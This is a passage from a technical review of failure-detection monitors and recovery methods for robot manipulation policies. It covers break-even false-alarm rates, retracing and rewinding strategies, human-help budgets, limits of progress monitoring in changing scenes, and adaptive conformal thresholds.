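2. The monitor detects 87.9% of failures, on average at step 133 of 220. Each detection saves 87 steps, or 0.090 resets.
3. False alarms come at step 62 on average, in attempts that would have succeeded at step 116. Skipping those 54 steps saves 0.056, and a fresh start costs 0.297, so each false alarm loses 1 + 0.297 − 0.056 = 1.241 resets.
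4. The break-even rate is 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.090 / 1.241, or about 1.0%.

A false alarm thus loses about 14 times as much as a detected failure saves. The researchers tuned the monitor to a false-alarm rate of 5% on validation data, but the rate on new attempts was 7.25%. Compared with never intervening, the monitor added 0.084 resets per completed task (95% interval 0.029 to 0.139), an increase of 28%. For $\pi_{0.5}$, the break-even false-alarm rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%.

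Even an ideal detector that recognised every failure at the first step would be worth using only if it raised few false alarms. The highest tolerable false-alarm rate was 2.8 to 3.3% for OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0 to 2.4% for $\pi_{0.5}$, depending on when the false alarms occurred and which attempts they interrupted. A conformal threshold that held false alarms to 5% would therefore meet its guarantee, but using it here would still lose time and money.

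Choosing thresholds to minimise cost did not help much. In five of eight combinations of monitor and intervention, the threshold with the lowest cost on validation data produced no alarms on new attempts. Stopping reduced cost in some tests where failures were common. For example, with a deliberately weakened policy that failed in 34% of attempts, a monitor modelled on SAFE reduced the cost per task by 0.043 resets.

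### What the cost model leaves out

Every failure in these simulations was a timeout, so stopping early could save only robot time. A real robot may also break a glass or spill hot liquid. If stopping each detected failure in the worked example also prevented damage equivalent to one reset, the break-even rate would rise from 1% to about 11%, and the same monitor would save more than it wastes. The finding that alarms waste more than they save therefore applies to tasks where failure is slow and harmless.

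The worked example also assumed how much a reset counts relative to a successful attempt. The monitor was still a net loss when a successful attempt counted as anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5 resets. If a reset counted no more than a successful attempt, the same formula would give a break-even rate of about 6.3%, which is still below the actual rate of 7.25%.

The recovery results come from one fixed script, two VLAs and ten underlying tasks. They also depend on the deadline. When the researchers gave $\pi_{0.5}$ a fresh time allowance after each restart, the result changed for 29 of its 55 failures.

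*Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) measured human and robot time on a small real robot arm that moved a cube into a tray and back. A reset requested by the robot took a person 8.8 seconds, and each success took about 50 seconds of robot time. If human and robot time are valued equally, a reset is worthwhile once it raises the chance of success by about 17 percentage points.

Even an easy reset is wasted if it doesn't improve the robot's chance of success, and the resets here did not seem to improve it at all. After a failed attempt to place the cube, the next attempt succeeded 8 times out of 13 (62%), compared with 60% overall. Telrandhe and Sharma replayed the logs and found no moment when asking for help would have been worthwhile. A rule that called a person after two failures in a row saved no robot time, although five sessions are too few to compare the rules reliably.

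### Interventions that pay

The same alarm can become useful if the response to it has a lower cost. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had alarms trigger the recovery script instead of a reset, the extra cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13, though on the altered tasks no monitor clearly did better than never intervening. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared several repairs in simulation, starting each from the same states at the moment of the alarm. Waiting for the next action chunk had a rescue rate of 7.4% and a harm rate of 4.8%. Rewriting the rest of the current chunk, with larger departures from the old plan when the estimated risk was higher, had a rescue rate of 16.9% and a harm rate of 2.8%.

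*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) tests a simple retraction method called Backtrack. A small network uses the VLA's internal activations to predict whether the attempt will fail. After an alarm, the arm retraces its recent movements, reopening the gripper if it passes the point of a grasp, and the unchanged policy tries again. Backtrack does not put displaced objects back.

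For $\pi_{0.5}$, an alarm threshold of 0.99 on the predicted probability of failure caught 80% of failures with 2.0% false alarms. A threshold of 0.9 caught 96% with 6.1% false alarms. Only about 5% of these test attempts failed, so about two thirds of alarms were correct at the higher threshold and fewer than half at the lower one.

The table shows success rates on LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated tasks with several steps. Retracing counts toward the time limit, which is the same with and without Backtrack.

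| Policy | Policy alone | With Backtrack | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |

The time limit was twice the usual one, which left room for a second try. The extra time alone does not explain the gains, since the policies without Backtrack had it too. On the three sets of shorter tasks, where the policies already succeeded in 85 to 99% of attempts, Backtrack's effect was mostly small and sometimes slightly negative.

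Catching more failures did not lead to more successes for $\pi_{0.5}$. When the arm always retraced 50 steps, success rose by 1.6 percentage points at the 0.99 threshold and by 0.8 at 0.9. When it could retrace up to 150 steps, success fell by 1.9 points at the 0.9 threshold. Landeg and Tambe suggest that frequent long retreats use up too much of the time limit.

Under stop-and-reset, even the 2.0% false-alarm rate would be too high. With the figures from the worked example and a policy that fails in 5% of attempts, an otherwise ideal detector would be worth acting on only if its false-alarm rate were below about 1%. A higher rate is acceptable under backtrack because the robot can often still finish after a needless retreat.

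### Counting the time an intervention takes

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ACRO*, include the time for an intervention directly in their rule. They compare two probabilities of finishing before the deadline:

$$A = V(s') - Q(s, a)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the probability of success if the robot carries out its proposed action $a$ and continues. $V(s')$ is the probability of success if it first returns to an earlier position and resumes from the resulting state $s'$, with the return time deducted. Suppose 100 steps remain and the return takes 50. If continuing has a 30% chance of success and a new try with 50 steps left has a 40% chance, the advantage of returning is 10 percentage points. It would be 40 points if the return took no time, since a new try with 100 steps left has a 70% chance.

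The working system approximates this rule, because searching at every step for a good place to return to would take too long. A classifier uses the last eight $Q$ estimates to predict whether the attempt will fail. After an alarm, the system chooses the point on the robot's recent path with the highest recorded $V$, and the robot takes a shortcut back to it. Those values were recorded when the robot first reached each point, so they don't account for the time needed to return.

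Lee and colleagues set the threshold so that about 20% of successful attempts would raise an alarm. Rewinding the robot after an alarm still raised the success rate from 60.7% to 68.0% in 600 simulated household trials, with time spent rewinding counted against the time limit. The method succeeded in 70 trials that the policy alone had failed and failed in 26 that the policy alone had completed. Rewinding about as often but at fixed intervals gained 50 trials and lost 57. On a real arm, the method increased successes from 26 to 39 out of 60.

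Most of the net gain came from tasks such as opening doors and drawers, which gained 33 successes and lost 4. Pick-and-place tasks gained 17 and lost 14, perhaps because a needless return is more likely to spoil a grasp than to close a door.

These counts also give a break-even point. An intervention method that rescues a share $r$ of failures and ruins a share $l$ of successes raises the success rate only if the policy's failure rate exceeds $l/(r + l)$. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) applies this condition to language-model agents. The paper's monitor had an AUROC of 0.94, yet acting on its alarms lowered one model's success on a question-answering test by about 26 percentage points. The table compares ACRO and fixed rewinds with the paper's pilot in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks.

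| Intervention | Failures rescued | Successes ruined | Break-even failure rate | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRO | 30% | 7% | 19% | 39% |
| Fixed rewinds | 21% | 16% | 42% | 39% |
| Language-model agent in ALFWorld | 12% | 56% | 82% | 89% |

If its rates stayed the same, ACRO would reduce the success of any policy that fails in fewer than 19% of attempts. A developer who improves the policy should therefore check whether the alarms still help.

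The response to an alarm can also matter more than detection. In *Body and Soul* (2026), a general AI model called Astra supervised a robot policy and rescued 37 of the 85 scenes that the policy failed alone. Astra intervened in 46 of the 48 scenes that remained unsolved, and in all 11 scenes that the policy solved alone but failed under supervision. In one of these interventions, it told the robot to fetch a spatula that the robot was already using to stir corn. A narrower system with predefined recoveries did better in *RoboMonitor* (2026). In 40 real trials of packing reels, it detected 15 of 18 failures and recovered from 13 of them, with no false alarms.

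### A budget for human help

The cost rule requires a value for a person's attention, which is hard to set. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) instead lets the user choose the share of time steps at which the robot may ask for help. If that share is 1%, the robot asks when its estimated risk of failure is higher than in 99% of the states it has visited. It also asks in unfamiliar states, where the risk estimate may be wrong, using a second threshold set the same way.

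They measure the burden on the person as

$$B = C\,(L + I)$$

where $C$ is now the expected number of interventions in an attempt, $L$ the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and $I$ the length of an intervention, all in time steps. If switching takes 50 steps, two interventions of 10 steps cost 120, while a single one of 20 costs 70. The robot therefore returns control only once its estimated risk has fallen below the median, well under the level at which it asks for help. This makes interventions longer but less frequent.

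In one study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average and asked for help 7.9 times, compared with 5.1 tasks and 10.0 requests under the best earlier method that let robots ask for help.

A budget limits how often the robot interrupts a person, but it doesn't ensure that each interruption is worthwhile. If the policy improves until even its riskiest 1% of states usually end in success, the robot will still call for help at about the same rate once its thresholds are recalculated from those states.

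## Where progress monitoring fails in moving and changing scenes

Du and colleagues concede that part of their method "would not work well if the environment were very dynamic". That part is the step after an alarm, in which the robot chooses a new attempt that stays away from its earlier mistakes. The concession does not cover the alarm itself, which they did not test in a scene where objects or people moved on their own. Most of the alarm's weaknesses in such scenes are therefore inferences from how it works, though experiments on related systems support some of them.

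### How the robot chooses its next attempt

At an alarm, the system records the pose of the robot's hand and the opening of its gripper. The policy then proposes several action chunks for the new attempt, 10 in simulation and 3 on the real arm, where sampling more would take too long. Each action is a target pose, so the system can compare it directly with the recorded ones. It selects the chunk

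$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a_i}\;\min_{t,\,j}\;\lVert p_j - a_{i,t}\rVert^2$$

where $p_j$ is the pose recorded at the $j$-th mistake and $a_{i,t}$ is the target pose at step $t$ of chunk $i$. The inner part finds how close a chunk comes to any earlier mistake, and the rule picks the chunk that stays farthest away.

Suppose the robot grips a slippery carrot by its thin end and loses it. If the carrot stays where it is, a chunk that returns to the thin end comes within a centimetre of the recorded pose, while one that reaches for the thick end stays 10 cm away, so the rule correctly selects the thick end. But if someone slides the carrot 10 cm along its length, so that the thick end lies where the thin end was, the rule rejects the thick end and sends the gripper back to the thin one.

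The damage is limited because every proposed chunk still comes from a policy that uses the current images. If the carrot rolls to the other side of the table, all the chunks should move the gripper there, and the old pose only affects the choice between them, even though it is no longer relevant. Recording the failed grip relative to the object would solve this problem, but the robot would then have to track the object. Du and colleagues suggest comparing attempts by strategy instead of position, but leave this to future work.

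Their mathematical framework also assumes that hidden properties, such as how slippery a handle is, are drawn at random when an episode starts and stay fixed until it ends. A failed try reveals something about these properties that the robot can use on its next try. If the properties change between tries, that information may be out of date.

### Changed physics

The alarm did well when only the physics differed from the demonstrations. With slippery film on the objects and the gripper, it often sounded within a second of a visible slip. An object that slips out of a gripper usually comes to rest nearby, so the robot's lack of progress is a sign of failure. It is a less certain sign when objects or people move on their own, or when the robot is supposed to wait.

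One failure in these tests produced camera images like those of a moving scene. The real arm had only a wrist camera, so a bad reach could take the object out of view. The alarm came quickly, and the recovery movement brought the object back into view. If a person had taken the object away, the image might well have set off the same alarm, but no movement of the arm would have brought the object back.

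The width of a distributional prediction might also reveal a change in physics. Stan's (2025) bachelor's thesis, *Detecting Environment Changes via Quantile Spread in Quantile Regression Deep-Q Networks*, tested this in CartPole, a simulation in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. Stan trained a network on a pole of length 0.5 to predict ten quantiles of the return, then ran 100 episodes at each of several pole lengths. The table shows the difference between the 75% and 25% quantiles, averaged over the second half of the episodes.

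| Pole length | Average spread |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 |
| 0.45 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 (training) | 0.19 |
| 0.55 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 2.18 |
| 2 | 2.64 |
| 3 | 2.19 |
| 10 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 1.03 |

The spread hardly changed when the pole was 10% longer or shorter. It was 14 times as large at a length of 2 but fell at greater lengths, and a pole 40 times the trained length gave a smaller spread than one twice the trained length. Stan concludes that the spread grows as the physics moves further from training, but for longer poles the figures support this only up to a length of 2.

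The prediction's spread tripled for the shortest pole, yet the agent balanced it for the full 500 steps, so a failure monitor based on the spread could have raised a false alarm. The longest poles fell early, and some of their spread may come from the unfamiliar angles of a falling pole rather than from its length. The agent also received exact positions and velocities, which a camera image does not provide.

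A spread that grows with the change in physics would be a problem for the rule of Du and colleagues, because wider predictions raise the upper bound. If the spread of a progress network also grew 14-fold, the margin in the idealised 20-step window would increase from 4.62 points to 66, and the monitor would raise no alarm at any realistic pace. It would need a second alarm for unusually wide predictions to make use of the spread.

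### Progress that the robot did not cause

The alarm rule does not distinguish changes in progress caused by the robot from those caused by a person. In a task with 150-step demonstrations, the expected pace is 13.3 points per window and the idealised margin is 4.62. If the robot has stalled but someone pushes the cup towards its gripper and raises the estimate by 9 points, the upper bound is 13.6, so there is no alarm. If the robot is exactly on pace but someone moves the cup away and lowers the estimate by 6 points, the bound is 12.0 and the monitor interrupts the attempt, even though the policy might have followed the cup. These figures are calculations from the rule, not measurements.

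Progress labels can account for help given before the robot starts. In Wang and colleagues' parcel task, an attempt begins with credit for the centring stage if the parcel is already in the centre. If a person centred the parcel while the robot was reaching for it, progress would suddenly jump by the same amount, which could hide a stall for the length of one lookback window.

There is little direct evidence on how progress models respond when objects move during a task. In *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a person moved the target slot while the robot was moving, and the robot missed it and ended up misaligned. The paper credits its progress model's rewards with enabling the robot to recover, but this is its only example. The test did not use an alarm, and no published work appears to report how often progress monitors raise false alarms in moving scenes.

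### When waiting is correct

In *Robots that Collaborate* (2026), two robots spread a tablecloth together, and the researchers briefly paused one of them by hand. When each robot had learned by ordinary imitation, the other robot kept pulling and the cloth went askew. With the paper's training method, the other robot slowed down, waited, and continued once its partner moved again.

A progress alarm would probably have interrupted the better robot. By the earlier calculation for a 150-step task, a robot that stops after working on pace falls far enough behind within seven steps to trigger an alarm at the next check. The linear probe of Bhardwaj and colleagues measures delay from the start of the attempt, so it would still include the pause in its measured delay after the robot resumes.

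Sometimes the correct action reduces progress. *HABIT* (2026), a dataset for robots that work alongside people, measures how often a robot visibly retreats when a person's arm enters its workspace. The VLA $\pi_{0.5}$ retreated every time. If a retreat set off Du and colleagues' alarm, the recovery movement would do little harm, since the robot was already backing off. But the system would also record a mistake near where the robot retreated. After the person left, the selection rule would steer the robot away from what may have been a good grasp.

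A longer window helps with short pauses but not with long ones. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a short window to detect sudden drops in progress and a longer one to detect plateaus, and hands control to an expert in either case. This is sensible for a robot that gets stuck, but progress also plateaus when a robot waits for its partner. A robot can also recover from a real stall. *Event2Reward* (2026) shows a robot that repeatedly fails to grasp a fork while its progress stays flat, and later gets every object into the box.

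Adding pauses to the demonstrations would reduce the false alarms, but the monitor could then miss a robot that pauses and never resumes. How much progress the robot should make in the next second depends on what its partner is doing, and an expected pace of $k/T$ leaves this out.

### Labels that rise steadily

Labels based on elapsed time cause problems even in a static scene. *ProgressFlip* argues that they fail on long tasks because some actions are harder than others and execution speeds differ. The 2026 intervention system of Deng and colleagues still uses them, training on labels that rise evenly from 0 to 1 in every successful episode.

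*Beyond Monotonic Progress* measured how well such models respond to mistakes. The researchers recorded four tasks on a real arm, including folding a towel and opening a drawer, and marked the moment at which the operator began to correct each mistake. They then trained a value model to rate this moment lower than the moments before and after it. For a pair of moments, the loss is

$$L = -\,w\,\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{V^{+} - V^{-}}{c}\right)$$

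where $V^{+}$ is the value of the moment that should rate higher, $V^{-}$ is the value of the other moment, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $c$ is a fixed scale. The weight $w$ shrinks when the preferred moment is far from the marked one, because it is then less clear whether it belongs to the mistake.

The table compares this model with three others and with a variant of itself, on 20 held-out recordings per task. The variant was trained on progress labels that fall around each retry instead of on pairs of moments. TOPReward prompts a general vision-language model to judge whether the task is complete and uses the probability the model assigns to "true" as the score. RECAP-Value reimplements the value function of $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$. The first column of results is a correlation measuring how well the values rise over time in successful attempts without mistakes. The other two show how reliably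 a model rated the moments before and after a mistake higher than the start of the correction.

| Model | Rise in clean successes | Before the mistake rated higher | After the recovery rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | 0.903 | 0.329 | 0.917 |
| Robometer | 0.994 | 0.086 | 0.828 |
| RECAP-Value | 0.985 | 0.296 | 0.854 |
| Trained on marked retries | 0.987 | 0.740 | 0.967 |
| Same data, with drops written into the labels | 0.994 | 0.486 | 0.742 |

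Robometer tied for the highest correlation but was the worst at detecting the mistake. A clock would score 1 in the first column, 0 in the second and 1 in the third, so a high correlation on clean successes is poor evidence that a model can detect a setback. Adding a drop to the progress labels helped less than comparing pairs of moments.

The test is stricter than an alarm requires, because Du and colleagues' alarm goes off even when progress only rises too slowly. A model could therefore miss a drop and still be useful. The method also assumes that every retry is a decline followed by a recovery, which the paper acknowledges may not hold for exploratory or unsuccessful corrections. All the mistakes happened in scenes that nobody else disturbed.

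### Fast events and single images

Some failures are over before the monitor can react. The published algorithm of Du and colleagues checks progress only every 0.8 seconds. A glass that rolls off a table 75 cm high reaches the floor in 0.4 seconds, so the whole fall can happen between two checks. A hand moving at one metre per second travels 80 cm between checks. Checking at every step would shorten the delay, but the network's progress estimate would still have to drop by several points before the bound fell below the expected pace, and by then the glass may be out of reach. The good results on slips are consistent with this, since a robot can pick up a dropped toy lime again.

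A progress network that receives input from only one moment at a time also cannot detect motion. A ball can look identical in an image whether it is rolling towards the gripper or away from it, so the network has to assign both cases the same progress. Subtracting the prediction made a second ago from the current one does not recover the ball's velocity, because each prediction is only a level of progress.

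Experiments on policies suggest that this matters. In *Towards Generalizable Robotic Manipulation in Dynamic Environments*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that VLAs struggle with DOMINO, their benchmark of 35 tasks with moving targets. They attribute this to a shortage of training data with moving objects and to the reliance on single frames. But *Qwen-VLA* (2026) had the best overall result on DOMINO using only the current frame and no training on moving objects, ahead of models fine-tuned for the purpose.

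Seeing only a single image thus handicaps a policy less than one might expect, probably in part because the policy can aim again with each new image, so an error about the ball's velocity lasts only until the next chunk. A monitor, however, has to judge whether the whole attempt is still going well, which may depend on where the ball will be in two seconds. The information missing from a single image could come from the recurrent memory of Wang and colleagues or from the eight frames, a fifth of a second apart, that the retry-trained model receives. Neither paper tested its model on objects that move by themselves.

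### Monitoring the objects

Another approach is to check whether the objects and the robot move together as they did in the demonstrations. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RC-NF*, built a monitor of this kind. A segmentation model outlines the relevant objects in each video frame, and the system samples points $x$ from these outlines over the last 12 steps. A network then transforms the points into a vector $z$, taking into account the robot's state and the task. During training on successful demonstrations, the network learns to place normal movements near a centre $\mu$ that is specific to the task. The anomaly score is the negative log-likelihood:

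$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z - \mu \rVert^2 \;-\; \log\left|\det \frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right| + \text{const}$$

The first term is large when the movement ends up far from the centre. The second corrects for how the network stretches or compresses the space of movements, so the score reflects a true probability density. Processing one frame takes 87 milliseconds, 50 of them for the segmentation. The alarm threshold comes from held-out demonstrations.

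Zhou and colleagues tested the monitor on LIBERO-Anomaly-10, a benchmark they built by adding three faults to simulated tasks: the gripper stays open when it should close, the object loses all friction and slips, or the robot takes a book to the wrong compartment. The table gives the AUROC, counting the moments before each fault as normal and those after it as abnormal.

| Monitor | Gripper stays open | Object slips | Wrong compartment | Average |
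|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.914 | 0.894 | 0.490 | 0.850 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.875 | 0.855 | 0.529 | 0.821 |
| FAIL-Detect | 0.788 | 0.667 | 0.656 | 0.718 |
| RC-NF | 0.931 | 0.920 | 0.968 | 0.931 |

The general models came close to RC-NF when the gripper stayed open or the object slipped, but they did no better than chance at detecting the wrong compartment. They date from 2025, so current models may do better. Removing the robot's state from RC-NF reduced its score on the open-gripper fault from 0.931 to 0.633. In that fault the object stays still, and only its relation to the moving arm shows that something is wrong.

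These results are strong, but they come from faults in the robot's own behaviour or its grip, not from interference by a person or an object. Elapsed time may also have inflated the scores, as it can for the progress probe.

The closest evidence on changing scenes comes from demonstrations in which a real arm had to put a ball into an open drawer. When the drawer closed midway, $\pi_0$ without a monitor continued and failed, whereas RC-NF raised an alarm and paused the robot. RC-NF also raised an alarm when someone moved the ball from the gripper to the table and when the ball rolled behind the gripper. Zhou and colleagues do not give success rates or false-alarm rates for these trials. A monitor trained on scenes in which only the robot moves things may also raise alarms about harmless motion, such as a person nudging the ball to a spot where the robot could easily pick it up.

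### Recovery in a changed scene

An accurate alarm may not be enough for the robot to recover. With the drawer closed, withdrawing the arm and trying again would only bring the ball back to the same obstacle. In the demonstration, a person or a language-model planner received the alarm and changed the plan so that the robot opened the drawer first. When only the ball had moved, returning the arm towards its starting position was enough, because the policy could find the ball again from there.

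Retracing the arm's path, as Landeg and Tambe do, does not restore the scene. *Event2Reward* includes a simulated attempt in which a pot falls behind the stove and stays there. Moving the arm back to where it held the pot would leave the gripper empty. The rewinding method of Lee and colleagues has a related weakness, because it chooses where to return using values that describe the scene as it was when the robot passed through. Both points are inferences, as neither method's published results cover objects that move on their own.

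A simple precaution would be to estimate the value again after the robot has returned and before it resumes. If the new estimate is far below the recorded one, the scene has probably changed, and the robot should request a new plan instead of repeating the old one. This works only if the change lowers the estimate, which may not happen for a pot behind a stove if the value function was trained on successful demonstrations.

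### Adapting the threshold among moving agents

A conformal threshold becomes less reliable as deployment conditions diverge from those in calibration. In experiments, such thresholds have failed on altered scenes and new tasks, including the unseen tasks on which VLA-TuG often missed its targets. People make the conditions harder to match because they respond to the robot. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pedestrian who stops when a robot comes too close. If a monitor makes the robot hesitate, people will behave differently from those in the calibration episodes.

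Dixit and colleagues therefore adjust the margin during operation. Their system predicts where a moving object will be at the next step and draws a region around the prediction. One step later it sees whether the object was inside, and it updates the error level $\delta_t$ that sets the size of the next region:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma\,(\delta - e_t)$$

Here $\delta$ is the target error rate, $\gamma$ is a learning rate, and $e_t$ is 1 if the object was outside the region and 0 otherwise. The next region is large enough to have covered a fraction $1 - \delta_{t+1}$ of recent errors. With $\delta$ and $\gamma$ both at 0.05, a miss lowers $\delta_t$ by 0.0475 and enlarges the region, while a hit raises it by 0.0025 and lets the region shrink a little. If $\delta_t$ reaches zero or less, the region becomes unlimited.

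This limits the number of misses without any assumption about how the object moves. If $\delta_t$ starts at $\delta$, the number of misses in $T$ steps is at most

$$\delta T + \frac{\delta + \gamma}{\gamma}$$

which is $0.05\,T + 2$ with these settings. There can be at most 3 misses in 20 steps and 52 in 1,000, so the long-run rate approaches 5%.

The guarantee limits the overall rate of misses, but the misses can still cluster. If a person stands still for 100 steps and every prediction is a hit, the error level rises from 0.05 to 0.30 and the region shrinks. If the person then suddenly reaches across the table, seven misses in a row can follow before the region becomes unlimited. Seven misses in 107 steps are within the bound, even though they all occur in the third of a second when an accurate region matters most.

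Avoiding collisions also requires a planner that can find a safe path at every step. Dixit and colleagues simulated a drone dodging a frisbee, with 1,000 runs for each error target. The planner found a path at every step in 84% of runs with a 2.5% target and 81% with a 5% target. In those runs, the drone avoided the frisbee 99.2% and 100% of the time, respectively. A standard method that assumes normally distributed errors found a path in 97 to 98% of runs and always avoided the frisbee, but it kept the drone farther away.

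Later work has the same limitation or adds assumptions to overcome it. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) applies the idea to a learned safety value and bounds the average error rate, but acknowledges that it cannot rule out a bad action at a particular moment. *CoSMO* (2026) bounds the risk at each step of a robot's path by assuming that, given everything observed so far, the chance of the next error exceeding the margin is close to a known value. *When World Models Lie* (2026) limits the share of bad steps within a single run with high probability, but it requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, and a changing scene breaks that assumption.

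Progress monitors are also harder to adapt, because adaptation needs feedback. The frisbee's true position is known one step later, but the true progress of an attempt is unknown until the attempt succeeds, and is never known if it fails. Adjusting the threshold so that 5% of checks raise an alarm, whatever the cause, could suppress correct alarms. If the robot got stuck and every check raised an alarm, the update would treat the alarms as errors and loosen the threshold until they stopped.

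Updating the threshold only between attempts would be safer. After each success, the system would check whether the monitor had raised an alarm and adjust the threshold for the next attempt. With the same settings, at most 7 of 100 successes would include a false alarm, even if the scene changed gradually. However, to collect this feedback, the robot would have to keep going after any alarm in the attempts used for updating.
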